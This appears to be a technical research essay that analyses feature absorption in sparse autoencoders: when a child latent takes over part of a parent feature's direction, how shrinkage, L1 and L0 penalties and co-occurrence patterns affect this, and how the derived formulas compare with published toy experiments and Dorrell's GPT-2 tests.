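Shrinkage makes absorption complete when λ is large enough. Without it, the right side of the equation reaches zero slightly below the mean strength, at δ = 0.95 for a standard deviation of 0.1, and increasing λ would not raise δ past that point. With shrinkage, the parent latent fires only when the parent's strength exceeds what the child latent supplies by more than λ/2. If λ is large enough compared with the spread, the parent latent never fires on joint inputs. The best direction for the child latent is then the average joint input, which gives δ = 1, or full absorption.

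Lowering λ does not necessarily bring back the separate code. As λ approaches zero, δ falls towards the lowest strength the parent has on any joint input. If that strength is 0.6, the child latent still carries at least 0.6 of the parent direction, however weak the penalty is, because this causes no error. δ gets close to zero only if the parent is very weak on some joint inputs.

For any positive λ, the solution also lies above the parent's lowest strength, so the parent latent does not fire on at least some joint inputs. This is consistent with Dorrell's result, which rules out a child latent that fires only when the parent latent does. That would happen if δ were below every parent strength.

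### Variance or standard deviation?

Chanin and colleagues describe the 0.1 in their experiment as a variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.32. An earlier blog post on the same series of experiments calls it a standard deviation. With δ = 0.78, the parent latent would be inactive on about 24% of joint inputs if 0.1 is the variance, but on only 1.4% if it is the standard deviation.

The balance condition fits the observed δ of 0.78 better if 0.1 is the standard deviation. At the λ of 0.00003 given for the main experiment, it predicts δ = 0.65 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and almost no absorption for 0.32. With the larger spread, λ would have to be at least ten thousand times higher to produce the observed value. The synthetic-data tools now in SAELens, the library used for the experiment, also specify the spread of a feature's strength as a standard deviation, though this is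 weaker evidence about what the original code did.

Even with the smaller spread, the match is not exact, since 0.78 is noticeably above 0.65. The formula gives 0.78 at a λ of about 0.0026 and 0.80 at 0.005, the value the blog post mentions for the next experiment in the series, so this run may also have used a stronger penalty than the main experiment. Alternatively, training may have stopped short of the minimum, because the loss at δ = 0.78 is less than two millionths higher than at 0.65.

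The blog post's activations also differ somewhat from the paper's. In the post, the parent latent fires at 0.20, 0.10 and 0 on the three joint inputs, which suggests a δ of about 0.80. But the child latent fires at 1.37, which would require a δ of 0.94 if its decoder direction has length one. The post describes the same qualitative pattern, but no single δ fits its numbers the way one fits the paper's.

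A cleaner test would train autoencoders at several spreads and values of λ and compare the fitted δ with the predictions above. SAELens has settings for the spread and λ, and another that scales the child's strength with the parent's. If the child has no variation of its own, this scaling should bring δ close to 1, because the ratio of the two strengths is constant.

*SynthSAEBench* varied the spread on a much larger scale, in synthetic data with 16,384 features. It gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with mean strengths between 4 and 5. As the spread grew, decoder directions matched the true features better, as expected if more variation reduces absorption. *SynthSAEBench* instead attributes the improvement to high variance making feature directions easier to pick out. We can't separate the two explanations using this result, because the data also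 contain superposition and correlated features, and the autoencoders have fewer latents than there are features.

### An L0 penalty makes weak corrections expensive

An L0 penalty is the same for a faint activation as for a strong one, so a small correction may reduce reconstruction error by less than the penalty it adds. This calculation is also not from published work.

Take a merged latent that gives parent and child equal weight, so that δ = 1. On a joint input with parent strength a and child strength 1, the latent alone can do no better than a squared error of (a − 1)²/2. If the parent is stronger than average, the parent latent can remove this error by firing at a − 1, at a cost of λ. The correction therefore lowers the loss only if

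(a − 1)²/2 > λ

which means that a has to exceed 1 + √(2λ). With λ = 0.03, the parent latent should stay silent until the parent's strength reaches about 1.24. If the strengths have a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than 1% of joint inputs are strong enough. Under an L1 penalty with the same λ and spread, the parent latent would fire weakly on about nine tenths of them. The two values of λ do not measure the same thing, since one is a price per latent and the other a price per unit of activation, but the patterns of firing are clearly different.

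When the correction is worthwhile, the parent latent fires at √(2λ) or more, which is about 0.24 for λ = 0.03. An ordinary ReLU encoder cannot follow this rule exactly because its output rises gradually from zero. A JumpReLU encoder, which outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, can come closer.

If the parent is weaker than average, the parent latent cannot reduce the error, whatever the sparsity penalty, for the same reason as before. The merged latent supplies too much of the parent direction, and the error remains unless the autoencoder has a separate latent for the child alone.

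Merging now causes some error, so it no longer lowers the loss at every positive λ. If the parent latent never fires on joint inputs, the average error is half the variance of the parent's strength, and the sparsity penalty is λ lower than with the separate code. Full absorption therefore has a lower loss than the separate code when λ exceeds half the variance, which is 0.005 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.05 for a standard deviation of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found a threshold for a similar reason in their model, where a single parent latent loses the details that distinguish the children.

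Below the threshold, an intermediate code may be best. A child latent with a smaller δ leaves less excess on inputs where the parent is weak, but the parent latent must fire alongside it more often. An L0 penalty therefore allows a decoder with δ below 1, but it discourages the faint, frequent firing seen in the toy experiment, so the parent latent tends to be either inactive or clearly active.

### Three meanings of "partial"

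The term "partial absorption" can refer to the child latent's decoder, the strength of the parent latent's activation, or the share of joint inputs on which the parent latent fires. The three are related, but they matter differently to someone who detects the parent feature by checking whether the parent latent's activation exceeds a threshold.

The first meaning is that δ is below 1, so the child latent's decoder carries only part of the parent direction. This is a property of the weights and doesn't by itself determine whether a detector will work. With δ = 0.78, the parent latent fires on a joint input if the parent's strength is 0.9 but not if it is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues similarly separate what an autoencoder's decoder directions contain from which latents fire on a particular input, and caution that comparing findings about the two takes some work.

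In the second meaning, the parent latent fires only weakly on joint inputs. A detector with a threshold of zero would still catch these inputs, but one with a higher threshold might miss nearly all of them. The next table gives the expected detection rates for the toy experiment, assuming δ = 0.78, normally distributed strengths with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a child present on a fifth of the inputs containing the parent.

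| Detection threshold | Joint inputs detected | All inputs with the parent detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 80% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the parent latent would miss almost every input that contains both the parent and the child. It looks safe if you only check inputs with the parent alone, where the latent's activation is close to 1. The overall detection rate is 80%, but nearly all the errors fall on inputs that contain the child.

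A threshold of zero avoids this in the toy model, which has no superposition. With superposition, it would also count activations caused by interference as detections. *SynthSAEBench* uses a threshold of zero and finds that autoencoders become worse detectors as the spread of feature strengths grows, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. Raising the threshold to exclude interference also misses the inputs on which absorption has weakened the parent latent.

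*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoder features, points out that shrinkage can also weaken activations. In the toy experiment, this effect is far too small to explain an activation of 0.22 when the feature has strength 1. With λ = 0.00003, shrinkage lowers the activation by 0.000015, and even a λ of 0.005 would lower it by only 0.0025. Shrinkage also affects the parent latent when the parent appears alone, whereas absorption weakens it only when the child is present.

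In the third meaning, the parent latent is silent on some joint inputs and fires on others. No threshold can recover the silent cases, because their activation is exactly zero, the same as when the parent is absent. In the toy experiment, these are the joint inputs on which the parent is weakest. When a parent has many children, how often its latent is silent can also differ from child to child, because each child latent has its own δ. For example, if "starts with S" varies little in strength on "short" but a lot on another word, the parent latent could be silent on "short" and fire on most occurrences of the other word.

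For real language models, Chanin and colleagues count only cases in which the parent latent does not fire at all. They consider this the better criterion for judging whether a latent works as a classifier, but suggest that a measure of an autoencoder's overall absorption could also include weak firing. The two counts can differ greatly. In the toy experiment with a standard deviation of 0.1, only 1.4% of joint inputs would count as absorbed by the strict criterion, although the child latent supplies more than three quarters of the average parent strength on all of them.

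## When the child sometimes appears without the parent

Under a strict hierarchy, the child latent can carry the parent direction without adding reconstruction error, because the child never appears alone. Many implications in language are looser. For example, a network might represent the word "short" without also representing its first letter in a passage where spelling is irrelevant. The proof by Chanin and colleagues and a blog post that makes the same argument, *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, both exclude such inputs by setting p01, the probability of the child alone, to zero. If these inputs are allowed, with all feature strengths back at 1, absorption adds reconstruction error, which training must balance against the reduction in L1.

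### Three runs with a 95/5 split

The October 2024 blog post on the toy experiments describes two runs of this kind, one with λ = 0.005 and one with λ = 0.02. Both use the same four perpendicular features as before, and the child appears with the parent 95% of the time and without it the other 5%. Chanin and colleagues list activations from a third run with the same split.

The earlier formulas predict activations on joint inputs of 1 − δ for the parent latent and √(1 + δ²) for the child latent. Inputs that contain the child alone require a third formula. On these inputs, the child latent's decoder direction is partly wrong because it includes some of the absent parent. The latent's best activation is therefore the length of the child feature's projection onto that direction, which is 1/√(1 + δ²). The next table compares the three formulas with the observed activations, using one fitted value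 of δ per run.

| Run | Fitted δ | Parent latent, joint input: observed (predicted) | Child latent, joint input: observed (predicted) | Child latent, child alone: observed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, λ = 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.61 (0.61) | 1.07 (1.07) | 0.93 (0.93) |
| Blog post, λ = 0.02 | 1 | 0 (0) | 1.40 (1.41) | 0.70 (0.71) |
| Chanin and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.67 (0.67) | 1.05 (1.05) | 0.95 (0.95) |

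In each run, one number accounts for three measurements. The predictions differ visibly from the measurements only in the second run, where shrinkage of λ/2 = 0.01 lowers the predictions to 1.404 and 0.697, which round to the observed values.

The parent latent still fires at about two thirds of its normal strength in the two milder runs, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the joint inputs. In the run with λ = 0.02, it would miss all of them, which is 19% of the inputs that contain the parent if the child's overall rate is still 5%.

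The autoencoder also makes a new kind of mistake on inputs that contain only the child. At δ = 0.39, it reconstructs 0.87 of the child direction and adds 0.34 of the parent direction. At δ = 1, it outputs half of each.

### Why a small λ already produces some absorption

Chanin and colleagues attribute the absorption in these runs to the sparsity penalty but do not calculate how much absorption to expect. The derivation below, which is not theirs, compares codes with different δ and at first ignores shrinkage.

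For small δ, the L1 cost of a joint input is close to 2 − δ, so the saving grows in proportion to δ. On an input with the child alone, the squared error is δ²/(1 + δ²), which is close to δ². Weighting each by how often it occurs, the loss changes by approximately

−λ · p11 · δ + p01 · δ²

At δ = 0.01, the saving is 0.01 units of L1 per joint input, while the error is only 0.0001 per input with the child alone. However small λ is, there is some δ small enough for the saving to exceed the error. The loss is lowest at about

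δ ≈ λ · p11 / (2 · p01)

Inputs where the child appears without the parent therefore limit absorption but don't prevent it. The best δ doubles if λ doubles, and halves if the ratio of these inputs to joint inputs doubles. For the 95/5 split, p11/p01 is 19, so λ = 0.005 gives a δ of about 0.05.

An input with the child alone can also be treated as a joint input with zero parent strength. When the parent's strength varied, δ fell towards the parent's lowest strength as λ approached zero. Child-only inputs make that lowest strength zero, so a weak enough penalty brings the autoencoder arbitrarily close to the separate code, though it reaches that code exactly only at λ = 0.

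The parent latent's decoder could also include a small component in the child direction. But inputs with the parent alone are about four times as common as joint inputs, so at λ = 0.005 the best size for this component is below 0.001.

### The penalty at which absorption becomes full

For larger δ the approximation fails in two ways. The child latent's own activation on joint inputs rises, which reduces the saving, and the error on inputs with the child alone grows more slowly than δ². The complete condition for the lowest loss is

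p01 · 2δ/(1 + δ²)² = λ · [p11 · (1 − δ/√(1 + δ²)) + p01 · δ/(1 + δ²)^(3/2)]

The left side is the rate at which the error grows, and the right side is the rate at which the penalty falls. The last term is a small extra saving, because the child latent fires less on inputs with the child alone as its decoder direction turns away from the child. Setting δ = 1 gives the λ at which absorption becomes full:

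λ = 0.5 · p01 / (0.293 · p11 + 0.354 · p01)

For the 95/5 split this is about 0.085, or about 0.086 with shrinkage included. Shrinkage also slightly changes what "full" means. At 0.086, the parent latent has stopped firing on joint inputs while δ is still about 0.975, because shrinkage suppresses the faint activation that would have supplied the rest.

Full absorption has a lower loss than the separate code once λ passes 0.044, but between 0.044 and 0.085 a partial code has a lower loss than both. The best δ rises smoothly through that range. Comparing only the two extreme codes would make the change to full absorption look sudden and put it at about half the correct λ.

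### The trained autoencoders absorb more than predicted

The formulas for the activations fit the experiments closely, but the formula for δ does not. At λ = 0.005 it predicts δ = 0.05, but the run gave 0.39. At λ = 0.02 it predicts δ = 0.17, with the parent latent still firing at about 0.8 on joint inputs, but the run gave full absorption. If the child appears alone 5% of the time, both trained autoencoders have a higher loss than the separate code would.

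If the third run used the main experiment's λ of 0.00003, as the paper's general description of its settings implies, the predicted δ is about 0.0003 and the mismatch with the fitted 0.33 is even larger. A λ of 0.005, as in the similar run from the blog post, seems more likely.

The effect of a given λ depends on how the training code computes the squared error. The calculation sums it over all dimensions of the activation, but some code averages it instead. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post on training settings, uses the average, with λ between 0.008 and 0.016. Averaging divides the error by the number of dimensions, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by that number. In a 50-dimensional toy model, a λ of 0.005 would act like 0.25.

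A different convention for λ can't explain the first run, because the parent latent shows too little shrinkage. Shrinkage should lower the activation of a latent that fires alone by λ/2. When the parent appears alone, its latent should therefore read about 0.88 if the effective λ is 0.25, and 0.98 if λ is 0.047, the value that would produce δ = 0.39. In the first run it reads 1.00.

These thresholds also depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but doubles L1, so λ has to double to keep the same balance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommends λ = 5, a thousand times the value in the first toy run, but for activations rescaled so that their average length is the square root of their dimension. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the training guide for SAELens, uses the same value in an example for a 1,024-dimensional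 layer. With this rescaling, that layer's activations have an average length of 32. If an activation of that length were made up of 16 perpendicular features of equal strength, each would have strength 8, and λ = 5 would act like about 0.6 in the toy model. That is well above the threshold for a 95/5 split, though by a smaller factor than if λ = 5 were compared with the threshold directly.

Stopping training too early is also an unlikely cause. At λ = 0.005, the code with δ = 0.39 has a loss about 0.00026 above the minimum. In the strict hierarchy, training reached full absorption even though this lowered the loss by less than 0.000001 in total, so it should have been able to reach the minimum here, where the difference in loss is much larger.

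The second run might have become stuck. Once the parent latent is silent on joint inputs, the ReLU passes no gradient to its encoder from those inputs. The encoder's negative child component matters only when the child is present, and the latent is silent on all such inputs, so training would not change that component. The child latent can still adjust, but on its own it would settle at a δ of about 0.97. An autoencoder that reached full absorption early could therefore stay there at a λ well below 0.085. This doesn't explain the first run, in which the parent latent fires on joint inputs and still receives a gradient.

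A lower rate of the child appearing without the parent would explain both runs from the blog post. If the child appeared alone in about 0.5% of the inputs that contain it, or once for every 184 joint inputs instead of once for every 19, the formula would give δ = 0.39 at λ = 0.005 and full absorption at any λ above about 0.009. Nothing in the written descriptions suggests such a rate, and it remains a guess without counts from the generated data.

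A rerun could settle the matter with little effort. SAELens lets the experimenter write a custom rule for which features fire together, and it reports shrinkage as the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the input's length. The experimenter would count the child-alone inputs in the sampled data, then train two autoencoders at λ = 0.02, one starting from the separate code and the other from full absorption. The two runs should end at different values of δ if ReLU silence traps the autoencoder, but both should end at full absorption if child-alone inputs are rarer than stated.

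### Why the child latent's encoder picks up the parent

At λ = 0.02 the blog post reports something it could not explain. The child latent's encoder direction contains some of the parent.

The activations in the table suggest a reason. A fully absorbing child latent should fire at √2 ≈ 1.41 on joint inputs, at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the child alone, and not at all on the parent alone. If its encoder responded only to the child, it would fire equally on joint inputs and on the child alone. Firing at 1.41 on the child alone would reconstruct the absent parent in full, for a squared error of 1, and firing at 0.71 halves that error. The encoder therefore has to respond to the parent too, because the two inputs differ only in whether the parent is present.

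Without a negative bias, a latent that responds positively to the parent would also fire on the parent alone, which is a far more common input. The proof has no biases, but *Broken Latents*, a follow-up blog post to the toy experiments, describes the series' standard autoencoder as having them in both the encoder and decoder.

Write the encoder's response to the parent as u, its response to the child as v and its bias as b. The three requirements are

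u + v + b = 1.41 (joint input)

v + b = 0.71 (child alone)

u + b ≤ 0 (parent alone)

Subtracting the second from the first gives u = 0.71. The third then requires a bias of −0.71 or lower, so v must be at least 1.41. The cosine similarity between the encoder direction and the parent is therefore positive but at most 0.45. A more negative bias would require a larger v and lower the similarity.

This subtraction also works on the observed activations, whether or not the autoencoder has reached its lowest loss. In the second run, the child latent's activation is 1.40 on joint inputs and 0.70 on the child alone, so its encoder must respond to the parent with a strength of 0.70. In the first run, the activations are 1.07 and 0.93, which leaves a response of only 0.14 and a cosine similarity of at most 0.13. In general, the response to the parent should be δ²/√(1 + δ²), so it stays small until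 absorption is strong. This fits the post, which mentions the parent component only at the higher λ. The explanation also predicts that the component should be unnecessary in a strict hierarchy, because the autoencoder never has to distinguish a joint input from the child alone, and the earlier experiment found no such component.

### How many exceptions it takes

All these thresholds are for an autoencoder with two latents for the parent and child. With a third latent for their combination, as in Till's example, it could reconstruct every input exactly using a single active latent. Full absorption would then be worthwhile at any positive λ, no matter how common the exceptions are.

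*Broken Latents* found a related pattern in an autoencoder with eight latents and four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. The autoencoder learned a latent for the combination of two features while keeping a latent for each feature alone.

Whether a latent is available for this depends on what else it could represent. For the 95/5 split at λ = 0.02, a third latent would lower the loss by about 0.0005 compared with the best two-latent code. Using it for an otherwise unrepresented feature of strength 1 would lower the loss more if that feature appeared in more than about one in 2,000 inputs. An autoencoder short of latents would therefore usually do better to use the latent for another feature, and the two-latent calculation would apply.

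The last table gives the best δ for two latents and features of strength 1, ignoring shrinkage. The exception rate is the share of the child's appearances without the parent. When exceptions are rare, the λ needed for full absorption is about 1.7 times this rate. An autoencoder caught by the ReLU could be fully absorbed at a lower λ than the table shows.

| Exception rate | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ needed for full absorption |
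|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.42, partial | full | full | full | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0.05, slight | 0.21, partial | full | full | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.01, slight | 0.05, slight | 0.17, partial | full | 0.085 |
| 20% | 0.002, slight | 0.01, slight | 0.04, slight | 0.18, partial | 0.33 |

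## Which patterns of co-occurrence lead to absorption

The hierarchies so far have had one parent and one child. In language, a parent such as "starts with S" can have thousands of children, and a hierarchy can have several levels, as with "labrador", "dog" and "animal". Many concepts also occur together without either implying the other. Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary show which pairs of latents can coexist under an L1 penalty. For larger groups, it helps to count the different combinations of features that occur and compare that count with the number of latents.

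### When two latents can coexist

Dorrell's idealised training problem, dictionary learning, has no encoder, so each input gets the activations that minimise the loss. Any local minimum of the loss must satisfy a condition on its latents.

For two latents, A and B, the condition is a check on a range. Take every input on which A is off, and divide B's activation on each of them by B's average over all inputs. If c is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions, then

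smallest ratio ≤ 1 − c ≤ largest ratio

The same must hold with A and B swapped. With more latents, the ratios for each input become a point in several dimensions, and the range becomes the convex hull of these points. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

The upper limit comes from a small change to the code. If we add a small multiple ε of A's decoder direction to B's, and lower A's activation by ε times B's, the reconstruction stays the same. The addition lengthens B's decoder direction by about εc, so rescaling it to length one raises B's activation by the same proportion. Total activation therefore falls by about ε(1 − c) per unit of B's activation.

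The change fails only on inputs where B fires while A is off, because A's activation would have to become negative. The autoencoder could avoid this by raising A on every input and removing the surplus through the constant b₂. This raises the penalty by ε times B's largest activation on the inputs where B fires without A. If this increase is at least as large as the average saving, the two latents can stay as they are.

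In the separate code for a strict hierarchy, the child latent never fires while the parent latent is off. Every ratio is therefore zero, so 1 − c must also be zero, but that would require the two latents to have identical decoder directions. An optimum therefore can't contain a latent that fires only while another one fires.

The fully merged code passes. At the usual rates of 25% for the parent and 5% for the child, the child latent fires at 1.41 on 5% of inputs, and the parent latent is off on all of those inputs. The largest ratio is 20, while 1 − c is only 0.29. Exchanging the latents gives a largest ratio of 5.

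Feature splitting can also be stable, because if each dog breed has its own latent, no two latents are active together. Dorrell proves that a set of mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular decoder directions is stable as long as all of them are sometimes off at once. If exactly one category were present on every input, the code would be unstable, because the constant b₂ could then supply part of the reconstruction.

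Two latents can fire together most of the time and still be stable if each sometimes reaches its full strength while the other is off. Dorrell trained two-element dictionaries on three small datasets and found that the features mixed substantially only where this condition predicted they would.

When a child feature has no latent of its own, the parent's latent takes on part of it, which is the opposite of absorption. For example, if "dog" has a latent and "labrador" does not, the "dog" latent's decoder has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features' directions are perpendicular. If a fifth of dogs are labradors, the best amount to include is about a fifth of the "labrador" direction, because the decoder then matches the average dog.

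### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On 65,024 tokens of OpenWebText, the web text used to train the autoencoder, about 3,700 latents were active more than 0.5% of the time. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, still with no violations.

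Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on unfamiliar data, such as French and German Wikipedia or computer code. For example, a latent for foreign words in English text fired very widely on French Wikipedia, and another latent, for grammatical words like "as", fired there only while the foreign-word latent was on. On OpenWebText, when the grammar latents in such pairs fire, the foreign-word latent is almost always off. Applying the autoencoder to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violating pairs, 146 at layer 4 and 22 at layer 6, all strict hierarchies.

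These failures show that the test does rule out some cases, but it is easy to pass. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a ratio of 100 whenever it fires. Since 1 − c is at most 2, the upper limit is met if the latent fires at a fiftieth of that strength on just one token where the other latent is off. The GPT-2 result therefore excludes strict nesting among these latents, but a child latent that fires alongside its parent latent 99% of the time would pass. The result also can't distinguish an autoencoder that has absorbed parent features from one whose features were never nested.

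The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a code can satisfy them and still be worse than another. They also leave out the encoder, which in a real autoencoder may be unable to produce the ideal activations. Dorrell tested all pairs of latents but only a sample of larger sets, each with up to 100 latents.

### Counting combinations

Dorrell's conditions are used to check an existing code, but predicting which code has the lowest loss is easier if we start from the inputs. With enough latents, the triangle argument favors a code in which each input activates at most one latent. Dorrell adds that inputs in the same direction from b₂ can share a latent.

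If each feature has a fixed strength, every combination of features is a single point and needs only one latent. An encoder with biases can detect each combination if the feature directions are linearly independent. For a combination of m features, the latent responds with +w to each of them and −w to every other feature in the group, and has a bias of −(m − 1)w. The sum is positive only when exactly those m features are present.

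The separate code needs one latent per feature, and the fully merged code needs one per combination that occurs. Merging therefore requires no extra latents if there are no more combinations than features. If there are more, the autoencoder must use spare latents, merge only partly or reconstruct with some error. This count applies within a group of related features, because the latents for unrelated features add their own contributions.

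A parent and one child are two features that occur in two combinations, "parent alone" and "parent with child". The calculations below apply the same count to other patterns and are not from published work. They assume perpendicular features of strength 1, decoder directions of length 1 and no shrinkage.

### Children that exclude one another

A token has only one spelling, so the words that start with S are mutually exclusive children of "starts with S". With n such children, there are n + 1 features and n + 1 possible combinations (the parent alone, or the parent with one child). Merging the parent into each child's latent therefore needs no extra latents.

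Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and has three exclusive children, each present on 5%. The parent is then alone on 10%. The expected penalties are

separate code: L1 = 0.10 · 1 + 0.15 · 2 = 0.40, L0 = 0.40

merged code: L1 = 0.10 · 1 + 0.15 · 1.41 = 0.31, L0 = 0.25

Each child lowers expected L1 by 0.029, the same as when it was the only one, because no input contains two children. But the parent latent fires on fewer of the inputs that contain the parent as more children absorb it. It fires on 80% of them if one child has absorbed it, and on 40% if three have.

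With five children at 5% each, the parent never occurs without a child. The six features therefore occur in only five combinations, and five latents that each merge the parent with one child can represent them all. Merging lowers expected L1 from 0.50 to 0.35 and L0 from 0.50 to 0.25, and it frees the parent latent. If the autoencoder is short of latents, the free one may matter more than the lower penalty. Using it for an unrepresented feature of strength 1 that occurs on 1% of inputs would reduce the reconstruction error by about 0.01, while the lower L1 reduces the loss by only 0.0007 at λ = 0.005.

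The result is feature splitting. Till's post suggests this may explain why earlier work found many latents for "the" in particular contexts. If these latents cover nearly every context in which "the" occurs, the autoencoder doesn't need a latent for the word itself.

An autoencoder without enough latents for every child usually falls somewhere in between. It can give the most common children their own latents and use a general one for the rest. Tang and colleagues describe absorption in much the same way, with one latent for specific subconcepts and another for the remaining related concepts. As width increases, more children get their own latents and the general latent covers fewer inputs, until absorption becomes splitting.

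When the children cover the parent completely, it is also less clear that the autoencoder has made a mistake. The inputs lie in five overlapping directions, and a parent feature combined with five children would produce the same activations as five features whose directions happen to overlap. As Shi and colleagues point out, a merged latent counts as a recovery error only relative to a stated target. In a toy model the experimenter chooses that target, but in a language model the activations alone may not determine it.

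### Children that appear together

Some child features can occur together, as when a sentence about science covers both biology and chemistry. If both child latents have absorbed the whole parent direction, the reconstruction of that input includes the parent direction twice. The parent latent can't subtract the extra copy, because its activation can't go below zero.

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs, and each of two children appears on a fifth of those, independently of the other. The parent is then alone on 16% of inputs, with only the first child on 4%, with only the second on 4%, and with both on 1%. The three features therefore occur in four combinations. The table compares four codes that use three latents.

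| Code | Expected L1 | Expected L0 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.350 | 0.35 | 0 |
| One child latent absorbs the parent fully | 0.321 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Each child latent absorbs half | 0.312 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Both child latents absorb the parent fully | 0.292 | 0.26 | 0.0033 |

The last row assumes that the encoder lowers both child latents from 1.41 to 0.94 when the two children appear together. Without this adjustment, the error would be three times as large.

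Absorption still has a lower loss than the separate code at any positive λ, but the two absorption degrees can't add up to more than 1 without causing error. Under L1, the best error-free division of the parent direction is equal, with δ = 0.5 for each child. A small positive λ pushes δ slightly above 0.5, and full absorption by both children has a lower L1 loss than the equal division only when λ exceeds about 0.17. The L0 penalty is lower when one child absorbs the whole parent direction, because the parent latent then stays off whenever that child is present.

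The same limit applies to larger groups. If five children can all appear together, each can absorb at most a fifth of the parent direction on average before some reconstructions contain too much of it. Absorption should therefore be stronger for exclusive children, such as words that start with a given letter, than for topics that often overlap. If children overlap very rarely, the resulting error adds little to the average loss, so each child can absorb most of the parent direction.

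Testing pairs of latents isn't enough. The code in which one child absorbs everything passes Dorrell's condition for all three pairs, yet the equal division has a lower L1 loss. The failure appears only in a joint test of both child latents on the inputs where the parent latent is off. On those inputs, the child latent that has absorbed nothing fires only when the other one does.

*Broken Latents* reports signs of this conflict in an autoencoder with 5 latents, 20 features, and shared encoder and decoder weights. Two child latents each contained part of their common parent and a negative component of the other child. The post suggests that the negative components compensate for the surplus when both children are present. The autoencoder had too few latents to represent every feature, so this is weaker evidence about absorption than an experiment with one latent per feature would be.

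### Longer chains and inseparable features

If "labrador" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", the three features occur in only three combinations, so merging needs no extra latents. The merged code has one latent for animals that aren't dogs, one for dogs that aren't labradors, and one for labradors. The "dog" latent has absorbed "animal" and no longer fires on labradors, which activate the "labrador" latent instead.

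When the features are present on 25%, 5% and 1% of inputs, merging lowers expected L1 from 0.310 to 0.274 and L0 from 0.31 to 0.25. The reduction on a single input grows with depth. If m features are present, the L1 penalty is m for the separate code and √m for the merged code, so merging reduces it by 0.59 for two levels, 1.27 for three and 2 for four. Merging also makes the deepest latents harder to recognize from their decoder directions. The "labrador" latent contains all three features equally, so its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58.

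Till's post gives an example that combines a chain with another feature. "Topology" implies "mathematics", and either can occur with the word "the". A narrow autoencoder might have one latent for "the" in mathematical text, while a wider one could add latents for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra. Each more specific latent reduces the total sparsity penalty by less, because its combination is rarer, so one would expect common combinations to merge first.

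Two features that always appear together imply each other, so a single latent can represent both. If they occur on 5% of inputs, merging them lowers expected L1 from 0.10 to 0.07 and L0 from 0.10 to 0.05, and frees a latent. The merged latent detects both features perfectly. If the features have fixed strengths, the activations contain no evidence that there were two.

### Independent features and spare latents

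Two independent features produce three combinations: the first alone, the second alone, and both together. To merge them without error, an autoencoder needs a third latent for inputs where both are present. If each feature is present on 20% of inputs, the third latent lowers expected L1 from 0.400 to 0.377 and L0 from 0.40 to 0.36. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and ten independent features produce 1,023. No realistic autoencoder could give every combination a latent, but it could give latents to the most frequent ones.

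Dorrell's results show why a spare latent is useful here even though the two original latents can coexist. A new latent lowers the loss if some input lies more than λ/2 from its reconstruction. In the separate code, shrinkage reduces each active latent by λ/2. An input with one feature therefore lies exactly λ/2 from its reconstruction, but an input with two perpendicular features lies 0.71λ away, so a spare latent that points in the direction of this combination lowers the loss at any positive λ.

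Training doesn't always merge features, even when spare latents are available. In the *Broken Latents* experiment with four independent features and four spare latents, six pairs could have merged, but only one did. Of the other three spare latents, two died and one duplicated an existing latent.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses data in which every input activates one feature from each of two sets, a pattern between independence and hierarchy. The autoencoders tended to represent pairs rather than single features across wide ranges of λ and learning rate, and did so even more consistently when the strengths of the two active features varied independently.

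The geometry of the toy model helps explain this. The model stores the features in a plane, with the two members of each set pointing in opposite directions, so the inputs fill a square. Latents pointing at the corners represent pairs, and latents pointing at the sides represent single features. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, expected L1 is 0.94 with corner latents and 1 with side latents. Also, nothing in the inputs identifies the sides as the true features.

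The post then made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. More autoencoders found the true features, but many still learned pairs. The L1 penalty doesn't explain why they learned pairs, because it now averages about 0.63 for single-feature latents and 0.77 for pairs. Single-feature latents should have the lower penalty whenever more than about 22% of inputs contain just one feature. The autoencoders that still learned pairs had apparently settled on a worse solution.

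Autoencoders should be less likely to learn pairs of features when the sets are larger. Two sets of ten contain 20 features but allow 100 pairs with one feature from each set. If all pairs are equally common, each occurs on only 1% of inputs. The post predicts that autoencoders will recover the individual features in that case, but reports no test of this.

### Many nested pairs at once

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested whether training produces merged latents when there are many hierarchies. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs, and the share of pairs with a strict hierarchy ranged from none to all. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders under a fixed protocol, then another 3,300 with a faster training method and a wider range of settings.

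No autoencoder recovered all the features or learned a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every pair was nested. In the first 200 runs, the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. The share of latents that were active was also 10 to 28 times the share of features that were active in the data.

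The autoencoders rarely found individual features either, so the absence of mergers is not evidence for the separate code. The conditions also gave merging less of an advantage than in the small toy models. A nested child appeared on only one input in 1,024, about a fiftieth of the usual 5%, and the parent's and child's strengths varied independently between 1 and 2, so no single direction could fit every input containing both. Still, the experiment shows that a calculation for two features may not describe training with hundreds of overlapping ones.

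### Parent latents that replace their children

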